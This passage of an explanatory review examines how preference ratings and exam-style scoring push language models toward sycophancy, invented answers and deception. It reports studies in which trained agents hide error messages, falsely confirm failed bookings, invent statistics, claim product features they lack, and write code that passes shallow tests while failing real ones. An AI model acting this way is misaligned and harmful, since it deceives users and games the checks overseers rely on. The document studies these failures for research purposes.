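Ratings aren't the only training data that could teach a model to agree with users. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern of internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers in three open models, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In two of the three models, preference datasets activated the pattern about as strongly on average as the sample conversations that developers use for fine-tuning before collecting any ratings. There was much more fine-tuning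 data, and the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly in each model were all fine-tuning datasets. Yang and colleagues caution that strong activation suggests, but does not prove, that a dataset strengthens sycophancy.

### Kind wording in personal advice

Requests for advice often contain no claim that can be labelled valid or invalid, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how far an answer protects the user's "face", the positive self-image that people try to maintain in front of others. In *Social Sycophancy*, a separate paper from the experiments with approving chatbots, they compared the chosen and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets.

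Chosen answers contained significantly more emotional validation ("It's completely understandable to feel anxious") and more indirect language, such as suggestions in place of instructions. They did not differ significantly from rejected answers in how often they accepted the user's assumptions. They also weren't more likely to offer only advice on coping, such as telling someone in a bad relationship to take a deep breath. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that later work by Cheng's team found slightly higher rates of social sycophancy among preferred answers in four datasets.

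The two qualities that raters rewarded are mostly a matter of wording, while the two that made no difference concern the substance of the advice. This makes the finding less worrying, because a chatbot can sympathise with someone and still tell them they are wrong. *FIGS* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy over several turns of conversation, objects that the method used by Cheng's team counts warmth as sycophancy. Its experiments included cold replies that a language model wrote to score as low as possible on that method. These replies passed the Cheng team's test, but most failed the *FIGS* test, which checks whether a reply gives the user an appropriate amount of validation. Some of the small preference that Cheng's team found may therefore be a preference for ordinary kindness.

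### Ratings without a preference behind them

All of these analyses assume that a rater who chose answer A preferred it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue. They draw on research into opinion polls. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave unrelated answers when pollsters asked them the same question months apart. These answers, which researchers call non-attitudes, came from people who had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

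Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, and compared 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored. In 20 per cent of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers examined 44 of these inconsistencies in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. They classed 57 per cent as non-attitudes, because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. They classed another 32 per cent as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply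 could seem balanced or evasive. These shares describe only the inconsistent cases and depend on the researchers' judgment. People may also use a 100-point scale erratically and still choose consistently between two answers.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, one person gave a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control system 100 for harm and a reworded version of essentially the same request 0. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points lower on average. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

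If the inconsistency were random, removing these raters should not have changed the average much. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore see it as a bias towards leniency. Part of the pattern could be an effect of the scale, because raters who score every dangerous prompt close to 100 have less room to be inconsistent than raters who score in the middle. Raters also scored single prompts, not pairs of answers, so the 18.6 per cent figure doesn't show how many comparisons in a typical preference dataset would change. The researchers say it is still unknown whether removing or down-weighting such raters would produce a better reward model.

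Careful recruitment may not remove the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of it, and that it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a psychology experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained each decision on the following page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had chosen it. Participants noticed 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

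Some participants later defended the answer they had rejected. One, asked why Lucifer is known as the morning star, chose an answer about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the rater had a firm preference, which matters to companies that ask for explanations as a check on quality. People missed 91 per cent of the swaps, but that figure is not an error rate for training data, because the swap came after the choice and the original choice would have gone into a dataset unchanged. People could also no longer see the two answers side by side, and they had little reason to suspect a trick. Some of the explanations matched the original choice even though the participant had not objected to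 the swap, and 40 per cent of participants showed some sign of awareness.

Wu's participants agreed with the labels already stored in HH-RLHF, a training dataset, only 56.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. If each pair has one right choice, and Wu's participants and the original crowd-workers were equally good at finding it and made their mistakes independently, each group would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

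Replacing people with LLM judges brings different weaknesses. Wu had 15 language models choose between answers and explain their choices, then replied as though they had chosen the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time. Some models seem to have relied on their earlier explanations. When DeepSeek-R1 had given its choice without any reasoning, it accepted the false claim 52 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent when it had explained its choice.

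Most of the judges were much worse at withstanding pressure. When Wu correctly described a judge's choice but pushed it to change it, the typical model switched 91 per cent of the time. This matters less for a judge that scores each answer once, because nobody argues with it afterwards, than it would for a judge that could read a conversation in which the user insists on being right.

### Random error and shared bias

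Raters who answer without a real preference add random error, which largely cancels out, as it does when many people judge a headline. Suppose that 70 raters in 100 would choose the true answer on reflection, but a fifth of all choices come out the wrong way round by accident. The true answer then gets

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

or 62 per cent of the choices. The score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but the true answer stays ahead, and it will do so as long as accidents reverse fewer than half of the choices.

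Now suppose there are no accidents, but the false answer sounds more confident, which lowers the true answer's relative score by 1 for every rater. The gap becomes −0.15 and the true answer gets 46 per cent. More ratings can't fix this. With 100 ratings, a developer couldn't tell 46 per cent from an even split. With 10,000, the developer would be almost certain that people prefer the false answer.

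Wu's experiments suggest that random error isn't entirely harmless either. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. In the smaller of two models, reversing 16 per cent of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. In the larger one, it took 33 per cent. The usual test of a reward model is how often it picks the answer that people chose, and this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of labels were reversed.

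When Wu reversed half the labels at random, which leaves no information about preferences, the smaller model gave higher scores to longer answers. Reversing 30 per cent of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when these were the closest decisions, but did little harm when they were the clearest ones. In close decisions, raters are presumably most likely to have no firm preference and to be swayed by a confident tone or a bit of flattery.

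Raters can share a bias because they share beliefs, as with a popular myth, or because the answers push them all the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could have the same effect. Their idea is that long hours or distressing material change the state people are in when they rate, and so change what they reward. A tired rater might, for instance, prefer a soothing answer. The ratings then record an average over different states:

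recorded preference = average over states s of P(A preferred to B in state s)

If tiredness makes raters err in different directions, the effects mostly cancel out. But if half the ratings come from people whose condition lowers their chance of choosing the true answer from 70 to 40 per cent, about 55 per cent of all the ratings will favour the true answer, however many are collected.

Errors that raters share also reduce the value of having many raters. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n ratings whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other are worth

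n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 ratings are worth about nine, and no number of ratings can be worth more than ten. Companies often check quality by measuring how far raters agree, but this check can't detect a shared bias, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but report no data. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

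An experiment on a different task suggests that the design of the work can push people in the same direction. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 Americans to check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference.

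Participants' attitude to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors did. Sceptics caught more errors than people who were enthusiastic about automation. Checking a number against a table is simpler than comparing two essays, and it has a right answer. But if the same holds for comparing chatbot answers, a company that recruits raters from people who like using chatbots will get raters who share a bias towards believing them.

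## How a small bias in ratings can grow in training

If raters prefer a falsehood only slightly, training can still make a chatbot say it much more often. The reward model matches how often raters choose one answer over another, but optimisation can make an answer with a slightly higher reward far more common. A slight preference for the truth grows in the same way.

### The formula for the trained model

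The optimisation step maximises average reward minus β times the distance from the base policy. For any one question, this problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training that reaches this solution only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give, because an answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero.

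Suppose that a user states a mistaken belief, and the chatbot can either endorse it or correct it. Raters choose the endorsing answer 55 per cent of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula puts its reward ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, above that of the correction. The base policy endorses the mistake 30 per cent of the time. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for the other removes Z and leaves the odds:

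new odds of endorsing = old odds × e^(0.20 / β)

Before training, the odds that the chatbot endorses the mistake are 30/70, or 0.43. With β at 1, training multiplies these odds by 1.22, and the chatbot endorses the mistake about 34 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 7.4, and endorsement rises to about 76 per cent.

| β | Endorsement if raters favour it 55 to 45 | Endorsement if raters favour correction 55 to 45 |
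|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 5% |

The factor e^(0.20/β) equals the raters' odds, 55/45, raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the base policy's odds by 55/45 ten times. If the base policy had been evenly split, a β of 1 would have reproduced the raters' 55 per cent, and any smaller value would have exaggerated it.

Which column of the table applies depends only on which side raters lean towards. A developer who moved raters from 45 to 55 per cent in favour of correction would therefore cut endorsement from 76 to 5 per cent at the smallest β. Modest improvements in the quality of ratings can matter a great deal, most of all when optimisation is strong and raters are close to evenly split, as they seem to be in some public datasets.

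The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. An outsider who knew only a company's β couldn't tell how far training had amplified its raters' bias.

The result also depends on how often the base policy endorses the mistake. If it does so only 1 per cent of the time, the same 55 to 45 lean raises that to 7 per cent when β is 0.1. A model that already gives the right answer, whatever the user thinks, is therefore less likely to endorse the mistake after training. Heavier optimisation weakens this protection, and at a β of 0.05 endorsement would reach about 36 per cent.

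### When endorsement grows

A real chatbot can endorse a mistake in many different ways, some of them better rewarded than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens in this case. (In their paper β stands for the inverse of the quantity above, so their formulas look slightly different.)

Let m₁ be the average of e^(reward/β) over the endorsing answers that the base policy gives, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. Then

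new odds of endorsing = old odds × m₁ / m₀

Endorsement grows if m₁ is larger than m₀ and shrinks if it is smaller. Shapira and colleagues also express this as a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together:

change in the share of endorsing answers = Cov(A, e^(reward/β)) / Z

Here A is 1 for an endorsing answer and 0 for a correction, and the covariance is taken over answers drawn from the base policy. The covariance version is more general because A can stand for any other quality, such as a confident tone or an invented detail. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply similar reasoning to their hypothesis about tired or distressed raters.

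When optimisation is light (β is large), the condition is simpler. Endorsement grows if endorsing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in average reward the mean reward gap.

Under stronger optimisation, the kind of answer with the higher mean reward can become less common, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose, adapting an example from their appendix, that every endorsing answer has a reward of 1. Nine in ten corrections are curt and have a reward of 0, while the tenth includes a good explanation and has a reward of 2. The average reward is then 1 for endorsing and only 0.2 for correcting. If the base policy endorses the mistake 30 per cent of the time, training with a β of 1 raises this to about 42 per cent. But the stronger optimisation of a β of 0.2 cuts it to about 3 per cent, because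 the trained model concentrates on the well-explained corrections.

The Claude 2 reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested usually favoured corrections over persuasive falsehoods when the corrections were well explained, but not when they were bare. More optimisation against such a model could make answers more truthful, provided the base policy sometimes produces good explanations. It could also make them less truthful, if a few exceptionally appealing falsehoods outscored every correction.

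### When raters' choices produce a reward gap

Optimisation needs a difference in reward to work on, and in training on approval that difference comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues show that the relevant choices are those between an endorsing answer and a correction. For each such pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the endorsing answer. The measure of bias is

B = average over pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

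If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, B equals the mean reward gap, so light optimisation increases endorsement whenever B is positive.

B averages log-odds, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. Endorsing answers win 54 per cent of all choices, yet B is about −0.09, so light optimisation would favour correction. Bias in preference data is usually measured by counting how often agreeable answers win, but that count is not enough to predict whether training will favour endorsement or correction.

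Real raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive B still produces a positive gap if B is large enough compared with the reward model's errors in predicting choices. When the fit is poor, B and the gap can have opposite signs. In an example they construct with four answers, B is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest why raters might favour answers that endorse the user's view. A rater may find such an answer kinder to the user, or may share the user's mistake. From the second explanation, they conjecture that bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person already holds the opinion being endorsed. This bears on a question Lambert credits to John Schulman, whether prompt writers and raters should be different people. The conjecture would also make thumbs-up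 data riskier than paid comparisons, but Shapira and colleagues do not test it.

### What they tested

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour answers that endorse the user's view. They took questions from standard factual tests and added either a user's opinion ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The researchers scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences.

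Correcting answers had the higher average score for most prompts, but endorsing answers scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 per cent. This share was similar for three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so a larger model did not solve the problem within that range.

These percentages are approximate. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, one to support the user and the other to be accurate, so they also differed in style. The researchers acknowledge that a reward model might have favoured the more encouraging style, and they did not control for length. Some prompts also had no mistake to correct, such as one that asks "What is your favorite color?" and adds that the user thinks the answer is blue.

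They then tested whether these gaps predict the effects of optimisation. They used best-of-N selection instead of training a model. In this method, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With N at 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while one in the middle is almost never picked.

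As N grew, the model sided with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and less often on the others. The theory predicts this, but the test was not very demanding, because it selected answers with the same kind of score that defined the two groups. The test does show that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another model's.

Shapira and colleagues also compared a public Llama 3 model before and after reinforcement learning, and found that it sided with users more often afterwards. This is slightly puzzling if the reward favours correcting the user on most prompts. The reward gaps may be larger on the prompts where it favours agreement, or the model may be less sure of its answers to those prompts and so easier to shift. The model may also have been trained with a different reward from the ones they measured.

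The theory assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, and it treats every question separately. Its formulas therefore leave out spillover between questions. For example, a model might learn from users who are right that agreement is rewarded, and then also agree with users who are wrong. Spillover could make the problem better or worse than the formulas predict.

### A penalty for agreement

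Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. When the user is wrong, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every endorsing answer:

λ = β × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the example with the 55 to 45 lean, λ is 0.20 for any value of β. This cancels the raters' bias exactly, so endorsement stays at 30 per cent. Of the policies that endorse the mistake no more often than the base policy did, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The developer therefore loses as little as possible of whatever else the model learned from the ratings.

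The penalty does not reduce the 30 per cent that was there to begin with. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, which is often the hard part. A penalty on all agreement would punish the model for siding with users who are right, as they often are in ordinary conversations. Either penalty also requires a program that can detect agreement, which people often express through hints or selective emphasis. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation might exploit such a detector's mistakes. They prove that their penalty is the smallest one that works, but they do not train a model with it. They do cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

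### Errors that raters cannot see

Raters who care only about truth can still train a chatbot to produce falsehoods if they can't tell which answers are false. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this case with a rater who sees only part of what an AI system did, such as a log of its work. The rater judges the system by what they believe probably happened. Standard training ignores the difference between this belief and the facts, so it maximises how good the work looks to the rater.

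In the football example, suppose a rater values a true answer at 1, an admission of ignorance at 0 and an invented answer at −1. The rater cannot look up the match and assumes that 80 per cent of the specific scores a chatbot gives are correct, so an invented score seems to be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, about 65 per cent of such raters will choose the invented score over the admission of ignorance, although all of them value the admission more than an invention. The reward gap of 0.6 is three times the one produced by the 55 to 45 lean, and optimisation amplifies it in the same way.

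In this example, the reward for inventing an answer depends on how much raters trust the chatbot. A chatbot that becomes more accurate could earn more trust, which would raise the reward for the answers it still invents. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value would disappear if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaves, but they consider this unrealistic.

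Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training on appearances can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better than the truly best system would, and raters overestimate it by more on average. In overjustification, the system reduces how much raters underestimate it, but does worse work as a result. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

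Their main theorem covers cases where the truly best system looks worse to raters than another system. If the same events always produce the same record, the system that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem does not establish which, so hidden information could lead to long, defensive answers full of supporting detail instead of false ones.

In one simulation, an AI agent installing software could hide error messages. A rater who saw no message was unsure whether the agent had hidden a failure or had never attempted the installation. When the rater thought these equally likely, the agent learned to hide its errors. In another simulation, a successful installation left no message by default. A rater who was 90 per cent sure that no message meant success trained the agent to skip the installation. A rater who was only 10 per cent sure trained it to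 produce long logs that the rater would have preferred not to read.

Lang and colleagues then gave the training process a correct model of what the rater could see and believed. This led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases, although they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the ratings contained no information about how much the rater minded the suppression, and more ratings of the same kind would not have helped.

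The raters in these simulations were formulas and the tasks had only a few possible actions, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how common it is. For chatbots, the size of the effect depends on how often raters miss errors, and measuring that requires experiments with real people.

### Guessing when abstention earns nothing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary exam-style scoring is enough to teach a chatbot to invent answers, even when human taste plays no part. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

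The base policy produces many guesses. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict text will make errors even if its training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. In a simplified setting, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on such questions, but scoring that treats abstention as failure discourages this.

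A deduction for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a developer wants answers only when the model is more than t confident, the right deduction is t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p(1 − t) is larger than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A deduction of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, 3 points above 75 per cent, and 9 points above 90 per cent. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a deduction of 2 for 75 per cent.) Giving t points for abstaining and none for errors has the same effect.

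Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, published in *Nature*, gives an example of the consequences. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

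The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and applied it, the safeguard improved every model's score at every deduction for wrong answers. At deductions of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

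The researchers changed the safeguard for the version with no deduction so that the model picked the better of its two answers, which makes that comparison less informative. More importantly, they did not train any models. The experiment shows that accuracy scores give developers a reason to reject safeguards, but it doesn't show how much guessing this has caused. The link to training is more direct where developers use the same all-or-nothing scores as rewards, as they can when a program checks answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, Vempala argues that penalizing "I don't know" as much as an error during training destroys calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

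Human ratings can penalize abstention even more than exams do. An all-or-nothing test gives a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same score, but participants in Nahar and colleagues' study were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that reward models inherit raters' preference for confident answers over hedged ones. A model could therefore learn to guess because of its ratings, its exams or both.

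### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different responses to changes in training. The table shows what each predicts if it is the only cause at work.

| Change in training | Raters like the falsehood | Raters cannot see the error | Abstention earns nothing in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show raters which answers are false | Falsehood keeps its advantage | Falsehood loses its advantage | No effect |
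| Deduct points for errors in automatic tests | No effect | No effect | Less guessing |
| Stop using human ratings | Falsehood stops growing | Falsehood stops growing | Guessing continues |

There is already some evidence that both human causes exist. Hidden errors can't explain the choices that Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues recorded, but they may explain why the crowd-workers in the study by Sharma and colleagues did worse on harder misconceptions.

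Another clue is how a model answers questions it has almost no chance of getting right. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a hopeless guess earns almost no reward, so the incentive to guess should fade as the model's confidence falls. But raters who like a good story, or who can't check it, will reward it however unlikely it is to be true, so a model trained on their ratings should invent answers freely even when its confidence is close to zero.

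Removing the user's opinion from a question can separate flattery from other falsehoods. *PhantomBench* (2026) partly does this by asking models about things that do not exist, and finds that they behave much as they do with rare but real concepts. A model that describes an imaginary disease is not endorsing an explicit claim by the user, although the question implies that the disease exists. Such tests can't show whether the model learned to invent answers from raters who failed to notice inventions or from exams that gave it no credit for abstaining. To find out, a researcher would have to train copies of the same base policy on different rewards, varying whether raters see evidence and whether errors lose points, and compare how often each copy invents an answer.

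## Training experiments that measure truth and approval together

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained copies of the same language models on different rewards and asked people to judge the results. Training on stand-ins for human approval made the answers more convincing but barely more correct. Models trained on correctness misled people much less. Other researchers have rewarded models for simulated thumbs-ups, customer satisfaction and supportive language. Most of these experiments made models less truthful, though by very different amounts, and in a few cases training for approval made them more truthful.

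### Wrong answers that more people accept

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model had to choose between two answers to a reading-comprehension question about a long passage, taken from the QuALITY dataset, and argue for its choice. In the second, it had to write a Python program to solve a programming puzzle from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, an average of 34 per puzzle.

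For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how people judge programs. People in a pilot study had checked programs by writing 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its puzzle. This reward agreed with human judgments (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63).

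The researchers then asked people to evaluate answers from before and after training. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an answer. The evaluations took about 150 hours in total.

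| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase did not come from the model failing on different questions.

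These figures also give a rough idea of where the extra approval went. If true correctness stayed the same, then

change in approval = extra wrong answers accepted + extra right answers accepted

change in wrong judgments = extra wrong answers accepted − extra right answers accepted

On the programming task, evaluators accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 after training and the same number of right ones. On the reading task, training with the Chatbot Arena reward led them to accept about eight more wrong answers per 100 and one more right answer. With the other reward, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers and five fewer right ones. They had not simply become more trusting, because that would have raised their acceptance of right answers too.

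In that last case, the evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. This is partly because the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, which is an error when the answer is right.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct, and had people evaluate the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than it had when models were trained on stand-ins for approval. The choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to explain most of the effect. But on the reading task, the new model's arguments were generally unconvincing because the reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

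### How the wrong answers became convincing

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. The inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer before training, and more plausible afterwards. For a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator accepted the answer because of them. This fits Li and Fu's finding that people are less likely to reject a false claim when it contains an exact number.

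The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The earlier version sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. After training, the remaining reasoning errors were subtler.

Training changed wrong programs in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator tried. They also had more complicated structures and fewer of the careless errors that evaluators looked for first. For one puzzle, the model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests before training and 26.8 per cent after. The evaluator found the mistake in the earlier program, which was more clearly organised, but missed the mistakes in the later one.

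The programming result is less surprising than the reading result, because the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed simple tests, and it learned to do that. What it learned did carry over to new tests that the evaluators wrote. But the reward included no human ratings, so the experiment is good evidence of what happens when raters check superficially, and weaker evidence that they do so in practice.

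### Time limits and model size

Three minutes is too short to read a QuALITY passage. The average passage has about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 3,700 words, and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. The programmers took about nine of their ten minutes and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

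The limits were the same before and after training, so they alone can't explain the increase in errors. The limits may well have made the increase larger, because people who have read the passage have less need to rely on the argument. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limits, but they point out that companies also use feedback from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each judgment. That justifies the limits better for Chatbot Arena votes than for judgments by the experts whom companies hire to check difficult answers.

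It may matter more that the paper's appendix lists the question and answer options, but not the passage, as the reading model's input during training. The entry for the reward model that learned from similar answers doesn't mention the passage either. If neither model saw it, the reading model had little chance of working out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check it. Training could then do little more than improve the arguments for what were largely guesses. The list may be incomplete, since the paper also describes arguments that quote fragments of the passage. Either way, chatbots that can consult the relevant document might learn to use it, because accurate quotations are also persuasive.

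Both models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the reading model was a version of Llama 2 from 2023. A stronger model would get more questions right, leaving fewer wrong answers for evaluators to accept, but its remaining mistakes would be on harder questions, where evaluators are less likely to notice them. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

### When the user can't see the facts

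Evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues could in principle have checked the answers, but chatbot users often can't, especially when the chatbot uses tools or has private information. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by language models. In one task, the chatbot tried to make a booking and got an error message that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error.

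During training, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. In other conversations it cast doubt on the trip, or asked for more details as if it had never tried to book. Williams and colleagues tried four kinds of task, and harmful behaviour appeared in all four within a few rounds of training, although the starting model had behaved almost entirely well in three.

A false booking confirmation is an attractive falsehood that the user will discover at the airport, after their thumbs-up is already in the training data. A developer could partly fix this by collecting ratings later, but that wouldn't help with mistakes users never discover.

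Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured a similar effect in a simulated shop. The user asked for a product with a particular feature and could see only the prices, while the assistant had some or all of the product details. The researchers varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest product and compared an ordinary Llama 3 8B model with a version trained to maximise users' immediate satisfaction.

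| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained version also received the top satisfaction rating for more than 80 per cent of its responses, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48 per cent increase.

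This is the largest clearly quantified effect on truthfulness in these experiments. Training multiplied the odds of a false claim by about 21 when the assistant had no information and by about 16 when it knew that the feature was missing. Raters need not have strongly preferred false claims to produce this effect. Under the formula for the trained model, with β at 0.1, a factor of 21 requires them to choose the false claim only about 58 per cent of the time. Their actual preference could have been stronger if the model was optimised less.

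Liang and colleagues also tested whether the trained model had lost track of the facts. They asked it separately, as a multiple-choice question, whether a statement was true, and treated the probability it gave as its internal belief p. They then compared p with what the model told users, where the claim y is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech made without regard for the truth. A score near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. Honest claims score near 0, and so do consistent lies, because both depend closely on what the model believes. Training raised the score by 0.285.

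Liang and colleagues conclude that training weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its statements more than it made the beliefs less accurate. Their measure of belief is rough, because it uses the probability of the first token in a multiple-choice answer. If they are right, giving the model better information would not solve the problem, because its statements already failed to reflect information it had.

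### Misleading with true statements

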